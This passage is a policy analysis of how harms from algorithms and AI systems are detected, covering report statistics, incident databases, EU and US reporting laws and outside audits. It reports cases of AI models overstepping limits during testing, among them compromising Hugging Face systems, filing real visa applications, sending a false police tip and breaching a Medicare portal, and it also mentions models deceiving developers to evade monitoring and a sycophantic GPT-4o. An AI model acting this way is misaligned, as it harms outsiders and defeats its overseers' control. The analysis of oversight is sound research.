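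Investigators could use the alarm to identify which applications to examine, but even a correct alarm would not prove discrimination. For example, some applicants with a healthy debt ratio may have had a poor credit history.

### The harm has to be chosen first

Before running the vaccine test, Dai and colleagues selected the reports that mentioned myocarditis, so the test could find who was at risk but not which illness to look for. They suggest that doctors' published case reports in early 2021 could have led someone to make the same selection at the time. The test could have raised an alarm on 22 February only if someone had been monitoring myocarditis by then.

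Vaccine analysts can partly avoid this problem by calculating the proportional reporting ratio for every coded health problem. CDC's *Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) Standard Operating Procedures for COVID-19* (2022) describes this screening and also lists conditions for special attention. The list includes myopericarditis, a term that covers myocarditis, because COVID-19 itself can inflame the heart. The document dates from after the first case reports, so it does not show that CDC was looking for myocarditis from the start.

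Screening every problem works in medicine because doctors already have names for most of the conditions a vaccine might cause. Algorithmic harms have no comparable set of names. If the people classifying reports file both a lost friendship and an inaccurate answer under "overreliance", a rise in lost friendships may go unnoticed. More specific categories would help, but only with harms that the people who wrote them had already named.

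The analyst also has to choose the groups in advance. VAERS reports do not record race or ethnicity, so the myocarditis test could not have found a difference between ethnic groups. Groups can be based on something other than demographics, such as the batch of a medicine or the version of a chatbot. If two groups are over-represented by the same factor, the tests will usually identify the larger one first, so a small minority's problem may go unnoticed for longer.

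### Can free text supply the missing category?

People can describe a harm that has no category if the reporting form lets them use their own words. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines such descriptions from a large US hospital system. An AI scribe is software that listens to a medical appointment and drafts the doctor's notes. Doctors could comment on a draft inside the app, and they left written comments for 467 of 50,123 appointments.

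Software grouped the comments by similarity of meaning, without preset categories. The researchers then removed 77 comments unrelated to safety, such as feature requests, and grouped the other 390 again. The largest group, with 72 comments, concerned medication errors, including wrong doses and misspelled drug names. Another 37 were about confusion over who had said what or who was present. Doctors also complained that the scribe left out discussions of surgical risks and added conditions that patients did not have.

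Some of these details are more specific than a typical list of harms. For example, doctors wanted clearer instructions for gradually changing a drug dose, a request that a developer could turn into a test. But Dai and colleagues did not compare their groups with an earlier list, so the study does not show that free text revealed a new category. A careful tester could have predicted most of the groups. Researchers could check whether any were new by sorting the comments into an existing classification of AI errors in medicine and counting those that don't fit.

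The grouping method may also miss the first report of a new harm. In the first round, the software put 148 of the 467 comments in no group, although many of them clearly described safety problems. A comment unlike any other is especially likely to be left ungrouped. Someone therefore needs to read the ungrouped comments, which is manageable with 148 but difficult with a million.

An analyst could read free-text comments to discover a kind of harm, then use the sequential test to check whether one group reports it unusually often. She should run the test on later reports, because if she searched hundreds of old comments for the most striking pattern and then tested it on the same comments, she would often find a significant result by chance.

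### Unequal willingness to report

Of the 470 doctors who used the scribe, 415 never sent a written comment and one sent 151. The second-largest group of comments, 67 about sleep medicine, seems to come mainly from one specialist, so its size doesn't show that the scribe is worse at sleep medicine than at cardiology. When Dai and colleagues kept at most ten comments per doctor, a group of 13 sleep comments remained, so at least one other doctor must have contributed.

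A lack of reports is also hard to interpret. Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* quotes Ratwani, a researcher whose organisation's evaluations found multiple errors in each patient encounter, including missing and unwarranted information in draft notes. The comment rate in the hospital study was below 1%, which suggests that doctors correct many errors without reporting them, although the study and the evaluations may have involved different products. But some doctors in a separate survey said that scribes reduced mistakes, a benefit that a scheme for reporting problems would miss.

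People are more likely to report severe harms than mild ones. Shimabukuro and colleagues cite a 1995 study which found that VAERS received reports of 68% of polio cases caused by the oral polio vaccine, but under 1% of rashes after the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. At those rates, 68 polio reports would represent 100 cases, while 68 rash reports would represent more than 6,800. Ranking harms by number of reports would therefore be misleading about how common they are.

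Differences in how readily groups report harm can hide a harm completely. Suppose people in one group are half as likely as average to report when something harms them. With *β* set to 1.75, an analyst would find that group only if its relative risk exceeded 3.5. Assuming a limit on over-reporting keeps her from exaggerating the harm to a group, but it doesn't help her detect harm to a group that under-reports. People may under-report because they distrust the authorities, don't speak the language of the form or have little free time.

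People's willingness to report harm can also change suddenly. The CDC warns that media attention can increase reports about a vaccine even if the vaccine has not become more dangerous. News stories about emotional dependence could have the same effect on reports about a chatbot. To check whether dependence had become more common, an analyst could survey a random sample of users before and after the stories appeared.

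### False and coordinated reports

A small campaign can distort a small collection of reports. Suppose a group makes up 20% of applicants and sends 20 of the first 100 reports. Adding 24 false reports in the group's name would raise its share above 35%, the level at which *β* = 1.75. A company could also hide a real problem by sending false reports in other groups' names. If the group had sent 35 of the 100 reports, 41 of these false reports would reduce its share below 25%.

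In their paper on individual reporting, Dai and colleagues acknowledge that people might try to manipulate a reporting scheme, as they do when they flood a product with hostile reviews. One precaution they mention is verifying some reports. A bank's customers could supply an application number, for instance, and chatbot users could attach the conversation. Verification makes false reports harder to submit, but it may discourage people whose reports would reveal something private. A trusted intermediary could check the evidence and remove names before passing reports on.

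A reporting scheme should accept some mistaken reports. If people had to prove discrimination before reporting a bank's rejection, most couldn't report it, because the evidence is in how the bank treated other applicants. VAERS accepts reports without proof of the cause for much the same reason.

### People who do not know

Gailmard and colleagues point out that a reporting system depends on people recognising that a reportable event has occurred. A rejected loan applicant at least knows the outcome, but a woman who never sees an advertisement for a flat doesn't know that she missed it. A patient may not know that a scribe added a false diagnosis to her records. If nobody who suffers a harm knows about it, the harm's report-to-incidence ratio is zero, and collecting more reports will not reveal it.

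Organisations can reduce this problem by disclosing when they use an algorithmic system and letting people check the result. For example, the hospital could show patients their appointment notes so that they could correct or report a false diagnosis. Seeing her own results would not help the woman looking for a flat, because she would also need to know which advertisements other people saw.

Other people can sometimes report on someone's behalf. Dai and colleagues suggest that a scheme for ChatGPT could accept reports from users' friends and families. Someone who has given up her friends for a chatbot may think nothing is wrong, but the friends know she has stopped calling. They may not know a chatbot is involved, though, and she may object to them telling a company about her private life.

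## Incident databases and legal duties to report

Most people harmed by an algorithmic system never come across a scheme that collects reports about it, but some talk to a journalist or a lawyer. Incident databases gather the cases that become public this way. They cover many systems, so they are a good source of examples but a poor guide to how common a harm is. Some governments also require companies to report certain events, which could reveal harms that no journalist hears about.

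### Three databases

The AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor differ in what they count and how events are added. Sidhu and colleagues compare the definitions the three use. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor work.

| | AI Incident Database | AIAAIC | OECD monitor |
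|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system | A sudden event that becomes public and causes harm or could cause it | Events that led to harm ("incidents") and events that plausibly could ("hazards"), labelled separately |
| How events enter | Volunteers submit mostly news articles, and human editors check them | Volunteers and the public contribute media, legal and research reports | A news platform groups articles, and language models classify them |
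| Size in 2026 | 1,460 incidents | More than 2,200 incidents | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards |

The OECD monitor lists six times as many incidents as the AI Incident Database, but its count includes duplicates and general articles about a danger. Its software processes articles in four-day windows, so a lawsuit that stays in the news for months can be counted as several incidents. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for US cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, they found 77 matches for 2025, but three cases remained after they removed the duplicates and general articles.

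Human editors keep the AI Incident Database tidier, but its coverage depends on what a small number of people happen to read. Just 123 named contributors sent in 84% of its submissions. Most submit articles they come across, though some run keyword searches.

AIAAIC's definition requires an event to be sudden and public. Read literally, it excludes slow harms and anything a company settles privately with the victim.

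### What the news leaves out

An event appears in an incident database only if it meets six conditions. Someone must detect the harm, recognise that an AI system was involved and record the event. The record must then reach someone who discloses it, the disclosure must reach the database, and the event must fit the database's definition of an incident.

Even moderate losses at each of the six filters compound. Suppose a chatbot's shocking answer has a 90% chance of passing each filter and an unfair credit score has a 50% chance. The shocking answer then has a 53% chance (0.9⁶) of passing all six, and the unfair credit score has a 1.6% chance (0.5⁶). The database would contain 34 times as many shocking answers as unfair credit scores even if the two were equally common.

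Mengesha and colleagues give credit scoring as an example of a harm that is unlikely to be recorded. A model in a country where few people speak English gives lower scores to everyone in certain postcodes. No applicant can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and nobody has noticed the pattern by the time the lender replaces the model.

Self-driving cars are a rare case where news coverage can be compared with a fuller record, because California requires companies testing them to report every collision within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared those reports with the self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database. The database had at most four incidents in any month, while California had up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two monthly counts was 0.123, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship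 and 1 means a perfect one. Allowing for a delay in news coverage raised it only to 0.199.

Some of that mismatch is expected, because the database isn't limited to California and few newspapers cover minor collisions. The comparison shows that months with more entries did not reliably have more collisions, but it doesn't show that the database missed serious crashes.

News-based collections also reveal little about the problems that companies detect internally. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, selected 480 incidents from the AI Incident Database and found that internal monitoring had detected only 24 of them. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and lawsuits accounted for the other 95%. The share of all problems that companies catch may be higher than 5%, because those they quietly fix rarely make the news.

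### Why a count is not a rate

The number of entries a database gains in a year depends on three things:

entries = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × share of harms that reach the database

Exposure means how much people use a system, or how many people it affects. Suppose chatbot use triples, each conversation becomes half as likely to cause harm, and journalists become twice as likely to cover the harm that occurs. The count of reported incidents triples (3 × 0.5 × 2 = 3), even though each conversation is safer.

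Mengesha and colleagues try to separate these factors by estimating exposure and harm from whatever public data is available. They start with a question that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them, which event to count and over what period. In their main example, the exposure is conversations in which US users seek support from a chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They count cases where the chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them.

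| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Estimated conversations of this kind | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Bad responses per 100 conversations | 60 | 33 |

The entries suggest that the problem became six times worse. By the estimates, bad responses rose by about two-thirds, while the rate per conversation nearly halved. Mengesha and colleagues call this pattern "mitigating", meaning that exposure is rising and harm per exposure is falling. In a simulation that allowed for errors in their estimates, "mitigating" received 59% of the weight, "escalating" received 10%, and 32% went to the data being inconclusive.

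The two estimates are linked, because Mengesha and colleagues calculated the number of bad responses by multiplying the number of conversations by a failure rate derived from OpenAI's tests. The fall from 60 to 33 therefore reflects only the improvement in OpenAI's test results, which they assumed applied to every other company's chatbot. OpenAI ran those tests on deliberately difficult conversations, so the true number of bad responses is probably well below 4 million. A bad response also does not necessarily injure anyone. The estimates are still more useful than the jump from 2 entries to 12, because readers can see which assumption to question.

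For some harms, researchers can't estimate the denominator needed to calculate a rate. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify cyberattacks or deepfake scams, partly because attackers don't publish how many people they tried to deceive.

### Phases instead of rates

Abraham and colleagues respond to the same problem by giving up on precise rates. During an epidemic, health officials often have to act on incomplete case numbers, so they decide which phase the outbreak is in and choose measures to match. Abraham and colleagues propose six phases for a type of AI harm:

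1. No evidenced occurrence
2. Rare occurrence
3. Rapid expansion and unmitigated
4. Endemic and unmitigated
5. Endemic and mitigated
6. Rare and mitigated

The researchers first tried to assign phases with statistical rules. For self-driving cars, the phases they got from the AI Incident Database matched those from California's collision reports in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. They concluded that a panel of experts should assign the phases, using the statistics as one input. To show that this could work, they read through the database's incidents and picked out three turning points: Waymo's first incident in California in 2016, the arrival of its rival Cruise in 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal in 2023. But they already knew the industry's history, so this was a weak test. A better test would ask experts to assign phases as events unfold and check their answers later.

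Their study of deepfakes shows how much depends on judgement. To estimate exposure, they counted how many users of the code-sharing site GitHub had bookmarked eight popular deepfake tools. After adjusting for this and for media attention, they found a lasting rise in incidents from March 2022, about a year before the raw count surged. Under their six-phase rules, deepfakes qualified as "endemic and mitigated", but they overrode this label and chose "unmitigated" because nobody had shown that any measure had reduced the problem in a lasting way. Their choice is defensible, but a government might respond very differently to the two labels.

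Both methods, like the statistical tests on individual reports, can track only harms that someone has already named. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their own method.

### Which duties apply now

Companies know about some events long before journalists do, so lawmakers have started requiring companies to report them. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only China and the EU had adopted such duties for general-purpose AI as of July 2025. Three US states have since passed laws covering frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models.

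| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Little practical effect before December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | Enforceable since August 2026 |
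| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | Frontier developers | 72 hours | Take effect at the start of 2027 |

The European Commission's *Article 73*, the official text as amended in July 2026, sets these deadlines as outer limits. A provider has to report as soon as it establishes a link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It may send an incomplete report first. It must also investigate the incident, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause.

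Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the main rules for those. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among the fields affected. The rules for AI in these fields now apply from 2 December 2027 (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*). According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, the rules for AI in regulated products follow on 2 August 2028. Article 73 is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, but it is unlikely to produce many reports while companies don't yet have to treat their systems as high-risk. The Commission was supposed to publish guidance on the reporting duty by August 2025, but Latvijas Banka still lists it as a draft.

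The reporting duty for general-purpose models has progressed further. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes a template the Commission has published for these reports. The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the duty on 2 August 2026 and sent companies its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

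Mumtaz and colleagues also found no sign of a report to the authorities in 82.9% of the incidents to which they thought Article 73 was relevant. They searched public texts for keywords, and a company's report to a regulator is usually confidential, so the figure shows how little the public can learn about official reporting. It can't show that companies broke the law, partly because many of the incidents occurred before the AI Act existed.

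### Each trigger is a closed list

The EU's "serious incidents" cover only four kinds of harm: to life or health, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, and property or the environment. California's law uses the term "critical safety incident", and New York and Illinois have adopted its definition. It also has four parts:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
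- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. To count as catastrophic, an event must kill or seriously injure over 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation meant to provoke such deception.

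None of these laws has a catch-all category for other serious harms, so they have the same kind of gaps as any taxonomy. A magazine that closes its submission portal because it is flooded with machine-written stories has suffered none of the harms on either list. A chatbot's contribution to a user's suicide could fall under the EU's list but probably not California's, because a single death does not count as a catastrophe there and the developer never lost control of the model.

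The EU's item on fundamental rights is the most flexible because it refers to obligations in other EU laws, so it can expand when those laws change. It could cover a hiring tool that discriminates, provided somebody notices the discrimination and connects it to the tool.

Closed lists make sense because a company that faces a penalty for failing to report needs to know what it has to report. But they also mean that regulators hear mostly about harms they already expected.

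### The Hugging Face event

In July 2026, OpenAI models under internal evaluation compromised part of the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, checked the event against the definition that the three US states share. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was limited, so only the part about deception could apply. That part has three conditions, and all of them must hold:

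- The model deceived its developer. This is disputable, because public accounts did not show whether the models had tried to conceal anything.
- The evaluation was not designed to provoke the deception. Arnold and Llerena think the event arguably met this condition.
- The event demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk. They consider this the hardest condition to meet, because a breach with little damage is a long way from mass injury.

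GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recounts that California's officials later said the event did not reach the threshold for mandatory reporting. Arnold and Llerena's main complaint is that these laws require a company to report only if a model is already known to have been deceptive or to have become more dangerous. A regulator would often need a report to find that out.

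OpenAI did notify the EU. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, write that the AI Office found the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. They doubt that OpenAI had to report the event at all, since it didn't clearly cause any of the four kinds of harm. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that OpenAI did have to report the event, but warn that the duty may not cover future events.

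The question may soon have an official answer. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic, and that it was unclear whether the Act covers models that leave their testing environment. In another case, known as RubyGems, OpenAI filed no formal report. A Commission spokesperson confirmed this to Euractiv, whose article *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report.

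### Twenty visa applications

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model had submitted a real US government form during testing. Anthropic had told the model to fill in a practice copy, but the copy failed to load, and the model submitted the real form on the State Department's website instead. Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them.

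This event fits neither list. Nobody was hurt and nothing broke, so it is hard to call it a harm, beyond some wasted time. But the same behaviour could have had serious consequences if the applications had been complete, or if the form had been one that a government acts on automatically. Regulators would probably want to know about it, and they learned of it because Anthropic chose to tell them.

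Legal deadlines like the EU's 15 days start when the company becomes aware of an incident, so they don't help while it goes unnoticed. In another case that Anthropic disclosed, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic didn't detect this until late September, and told the police in early October. A deadline would have been more useful in Australia. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell the government after discovering that one of its agents had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

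### Near misses, internal use and independent investigation

GovAI, a research organisation, recommends that lawmakers extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. It also wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases. OpenAI allowed an outside investigation of the Hugging Face event, and GovAI says the voluntary investigations produced concrete lessons, but their limited scope left important questions open. An investigator with legal powers could insist on answers to questions such as whether the company had seen similar behaviour before.

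Arnold and Llerena propose changing what triggers a report. Companies would report whatever is most likely to change a government's or the public's understanding of the risks, including behaviour that is simply unexpected. This is a promising way to learn about unanticipated harms because nobody has to name them beforehand. But whether a behaviour is unexpected depends on whose expectations count. A company whose researchers had once predicted a behaviour could argue that it was no surprise, even if nobody outside the company had heard of it.

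Near misses also far outnumber accidents, and regulators could receive more reports than they can study. If an agency received 100,000 near-miss reports a year, 100 of which revealed something new, and its staff could study 1,000, choosing at random would find about one of the 100. Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies could combine routine events into periodic reports and send urgent reports only for the most severe events. This would make the number of reports manageable, but companies would decide which events were routine, and a new kind of harm could go unnoticed in the combined figures.

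Liability is a harder objection. Hoefer points out that a candid report may set out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, all of which could help a plaintiff or prosecutor. Companies may respond by writing less, or by looking less hard for problems. The Commission's template addresses this in part by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. GovAI proposes testing safe harbours, which would protect companies that report early and openly, much as the US aviation scheme protects pilots. An overly generous safe harbour could leave victims without a remedy. One compromise would be to keep the report itself out of court but let victims prove the same facts with other evidence.

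Broader triggers are also vaguer. Recognising a near miss requires judging what might have happened, and reasonable people will disagree about cases such as a self-driving car running a red light at an empty crossing. Arnold and Llerena would let regulators refine the definitions with experience instead of fixing them in a statute. They would also ask for little detail about the broad category of events and require burdensome reports only for a narrow one. That seems sensible, since a wrong decision about whether to report matters less when the report takes an hour to write.

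### The federal steps of October 2026

Sidhu and colleagues found no widely used system for collecting near misses involving AI. The US government has begun to build one. In October 2026 the White House's new task force on advanced AI, the Super Intelligence Force, said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It put a senior defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing the disclosure process. The next day three federal agencies published guidance on preparing for and responding to incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents.

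According to Hoefer, the guidance defines a "control incident" as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator had set. The event counts even if it affects no one outside the company, but not if an outsider tricked the agent into misbehaving. A control near miss stops short of a control incident but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

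This definition doesn't list harms, so it can cover unforeseen ones, provided an agent crossed a limit to cause them. The 20 visa applications look like a control incident. But many harms involve no such crossing. The version of GPT-4o that flattered its users did not disobey an instruction in a way that would meet the definition, and Starbucks's scheduling software did what managers wanted. A regulator who relied only on reports of control incidents would miss both.

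The guidance is voluntary, and Fischer and Presta write that no federal law clearly requires companies to report such events. How strongly the task force's "must" binds companies will depend on the process Michael designs and on the consequences for companies that ignore it.

### Systems beyond frontier models

The new US rules focus on a handful of companies. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, object that the RAISE Act selects the models it covers by the money and computing power used to train them. A cheaper model can be more dangerous if someone gives it control of a computer and access to a firm's accounts. Matias and Zhang argue that lawmakers should consider how autonomously a system acts, where people use it and which tools it has.

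They also want reporting duties to apply to everyone in the deployment chain. When a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, it usually can't see how the model is used, so only the firm that runs the model, or that firm's customers, could report an incident. Many of these firms are small, so Matias and Zhang suggest making reports easy to file. But wider coverage would worsen the overload, and a small firm may lack the logs that investigators need.

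Many of the best-documented harms came from software that no frontier AI law would cover. Arkansas used a formula to cut patients' home care, and the Dutch tax authority relied on a model when it accused families of fraud. Article 73 of the EU AI Act could eventually require reports about some such systems, but the high-risk rules will not apply to most of them for another year.

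## Audits by outsiders and users

People outside a company can audit its system without waiting for the company to report a harm. An audit is a deliberate examination of a system's behaviour or effects against some standard or question. It can reveal harm that the people affected have no way to notice. For example, a woman can't report that she was never shown an advertisement for a flat, but a researcher could create pairs of accounts that differ only in the user's apparent sex and compare the advertisements they receive.

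### Checking and exploring

Some audits check a system against a stated standard. If the vendor of a gunshot detector promises that it recognises 90% of gunshots, an auditor can fire blanks near the microphones and count the alerts. The result is easy to interpret, and another auditor can repeat the test. Other audits are exploratory, so an auditor might ask what changed in the city after the police began using the detectors and follow up whatever looks odd. That could have uncovered the delayed responses to emergency calls in Chicago. A check against a standard would find such delays only if the standard already included response times.

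Exploring also produces more false leads, since an auditor who makes many comparisons will probably find some differences by chance. She should retest a surprising difference on new data, as with patterns in free-text reports.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent proposal for auditing AI companies. Independent experts would mainly verify leading developers' claims about safety and security, and compare their practices with the companies' own policies, the law and the industry's best practice. Auditors could also choose their own measures and change the scope of an audit as problems emerge. One of the proposal's four risk categories is "emergent social phenomena", such as addiction to AI. Under this scheme, an auditor of GPT-4o would have had a reason to ask about emotional reliance even though OpenAI's launch tests left it out.

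### What the auditor can see

Many outside auditors see only a system's outputs. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) describes how researchers can collect them by sending a system repeated queries, creating fake accounts known as sock puppets, paying crowdworkers to test it, or surveying users about their experiences. An auditor who has only outputs can show that a system treats two people differently, but usually has to guess why.

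Internal records, such as the system's code and data, can help explain the difference. To find out whether anyone is worse off, the auditor may also need records of what happened to people afterwards. Few outsiders get either kind of record. According to Brundage and colleagues, most third-party assessments of frontier AI rely on public information and publicly accessible products.

### An algorithm that predicted cost instead of need

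A study of a US health algorithm shows how much outcome records can matter. Hospitals used the algorithm to choose patients for a programme that gave people with complex illnesses extra help, including dedicated nurses and more appointments. The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost the following year, and hospitals treated that prediction as a measure of need.

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, obtained records from a large academic hospital for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, covering 2013 to 2015. The records contained the algorithm's inputs and scores, and the patients' later costs and health. An auditor with only some of these records could easily have missed the problem:

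| Records examined | What they show |
|---|---|
| Scores | Black patients scored slightly higher on average, at the 52nd percentile compared with the 50th |
| Inputs | The algorithm did not use race |
| Later costs | Black and white patients with the same score cost roughly the same |
| Later health | Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score |

The relevant comparison was between Black and white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, above which the hospital automatically selected patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. From enrolment alone, an auditor might have concluded that the programme favoured Black patients, who made up 11.9% of the sample but 19.2% of the people enrolled. That conclusion would have ignored the fact that Black patients in the sample were sicker on average.

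Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year, probably because they faced barriers to getting it and had worse experiences with doctors. An accurate prediction of cost therefore underestimated how ill they were.

To estimate the effect on selection, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This increase measures the disparity, and a better algorithm would not necessarily achieve it. When the researchers trained their own algorithms on the hospital's data, Black patients made up 26.7% of the highest-risk group if the algorithm predicted chronic conditions, nearly double the 14.1% if it predicted cost.

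The harm fits under a known category, "loss of service or benefit" in the taxonomy by Shelby and colleagues. But people had missed that an accurate forecast of the wrong quantity could deprive patients of help. A check could have caught this too, if it had tested whether equally sick patients got equal scores. The usual standard was accuracy in predicting costs, which the algorithm met.

### What followed

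Obermeyer and colleagues had no contact with the algorithm's manufacturer until they finished their analysis. The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country and confirmed the result, providing the kind of second test an exploratory finding needs. At the same risk scores, Black patients in that data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. When the two teams changed the prediction target to a mixture of health and cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

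Other researchers have since turned the discovery into a checklist item. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* has reviewers check whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. This check is useful, but a reviewer can still get it wrong. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that the cost-based algorithm would have passed a conventional evaluation of validity, because cost is a reliable measure of how much care people use. The reviewer has to realise that people with equal needs may use different amounts of care.

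Routine checks have been slower to develop. According to *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models*, there was still no agreed quantitative method for regularly checking whether health algorithms in use worsen disparities.

### How users audited Twitter's image cropping

Users can audit a system without any special access. Shen and colleagues use the term "everyday algorithm auditing" for how people detect, investigate and make sense of a system's harmful behaviour while using it normally. They describe four phases: someone notices a problem, they tell others, people test explanations, and ideally the company fixes it. Many cases stop before reaching the last phase.

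Users often notice what experts overlook because they bring different experiences. Shen and colleagues describe a product team that spent months looking for gender and racial bias in its image-captioning software. After release, the team learned from users that the software labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches".

Their main example is the tool Twitter used to crop photos for previews. From 2018 the tool predicted which point in an image people would look at first and tried to centre the preview there. In September 2020 a researcher posted a screenshot of his video call with a Black colleague, whose face the video software had failed to recognise. Twitter's preview showed only the researcher, who has lighter skin. He flipped the image so that the two men swapped sides, and the preview still showed only him.

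Other users joined in. One made a long image with Barack Obama and the white politician Mitch McConnell at opposite ends, and the preview showed McConnell even when the two changed places. Someone suggested that tie colour might explain the result, since McConnell's was red and Obama's was blue, so a user swapped the ties, and the preview showed McConnell again. People then tested background colours, cartoon characters and dogs. Much of this was sound experimental practice, since users changed one feature at a time and looked for other explanations. Twitter had said it tested the tool for bias before using it.

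### What Twitter's own study added

The users' examples could not establish how often the tool favoured white people. One user tried to measure this with 92 pairs of faces, but that was too few to detect a modest bias. If the tool chose the white face 54% of the time, a sample of 92 would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021), who worked for Twitter, had the resources for a larger test, which they reported in *Image Cropping on Twitter*. They used photographs of celebrities in four groups: Black women, Black men, white women and white men. For each pair of groups, they joined two randomly chosen photographs side by side, recorded which person the tool chose, and repeated this 10,000 times. That reduced the margin of error to about one percentage point.

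Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) reports the results as differences from an even 50–50 split, which correspond to these shares:

| Comparison | Favoured group | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Women | 58% |
| White and Black people | White people | 54% |
| White and Black women | White women | 57% |
| White and Black men | White men | 52% |

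Users were therefore right that the tool favoured white people on average, but the bias was smallest among men, so the pair of politicians was a poor guide to its size. Some users had also complained that the tool chose men over women, but the study found that it favoured women.

The result also depended on the test images. In the user's experiment with 92 pairs, the photographs had plain white backgrounds and the tool favoured Black faces. Most of the celebrity photographs had dark backgrounds. Yee and colleagues suggest that the tool may respond to contrast, though they consider the evidence inconclusive. An auditor who used only one set of photographs could have reported a bias in either direction, depending on the set.

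The study did not confirm a complaint that previews focused on women's bodies. Among 100 photographs of each sex, at most three previews missed the head, usually because the tool had picked out something like the number on a sports shirt. The sample was too small to rule out a modest difference between women and men, and Yee and colleagues call the analysis preliminary.

Twitter's researchers also argued that equal percentages would not solve the problem, because people would still have no say in how Twitter presented them. In May 2021 Twitter began showing ordinary photos uncropped in its mobile app.

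### What the bounty hunters found

That summer Twitter published the tool's code and offered prizes for finding further harms. Software companies often run such "bug bounties" for security flaws, but this was the first for algorithmic bias. The week-long contest attracted more than 30 entries. Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge* reports that the winner showed the tool favoured slimmer, younger and more feminine faces with lighter skin. Others found that it rarely chose people with white hair, and that it favoured English over Arabic script in memes and lighter over darker skin in emojis. *Twitter’s racist algorithm is also ageist, ableist and Islamaphobic, researchers find* (Collier, 2021) adds that the tool had learned to ignore people who wore headscarves or used wheelchairs.

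The company's study could not have found most of these biases, because its photographs were labelled only by gender and ethnic group. Yee and colleagues also dropped any group with fewer than 100 photographs, which excluded Asian people from the main results. Age and disability are obvious things to check for discrimination, so a longer checklist would have helped, provided someone also collected the photographs needed to check them.

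Kayser-Bril reports in *Twitter’s algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward* that the tool focused on the last panel of comic strips and gave away the ending. This harm is minor, but it shows what open exploration can find, since few people would think to put comic strips on a checklist for bias.

Twitter's judges needed their own list of criteria to score the entries. The company says it was hard to make the criteria specific enough to compare entries and broad enough to allow for unexpected harms. Twitter gave different points for different types of harm, which may have influenced what entrants looked for.

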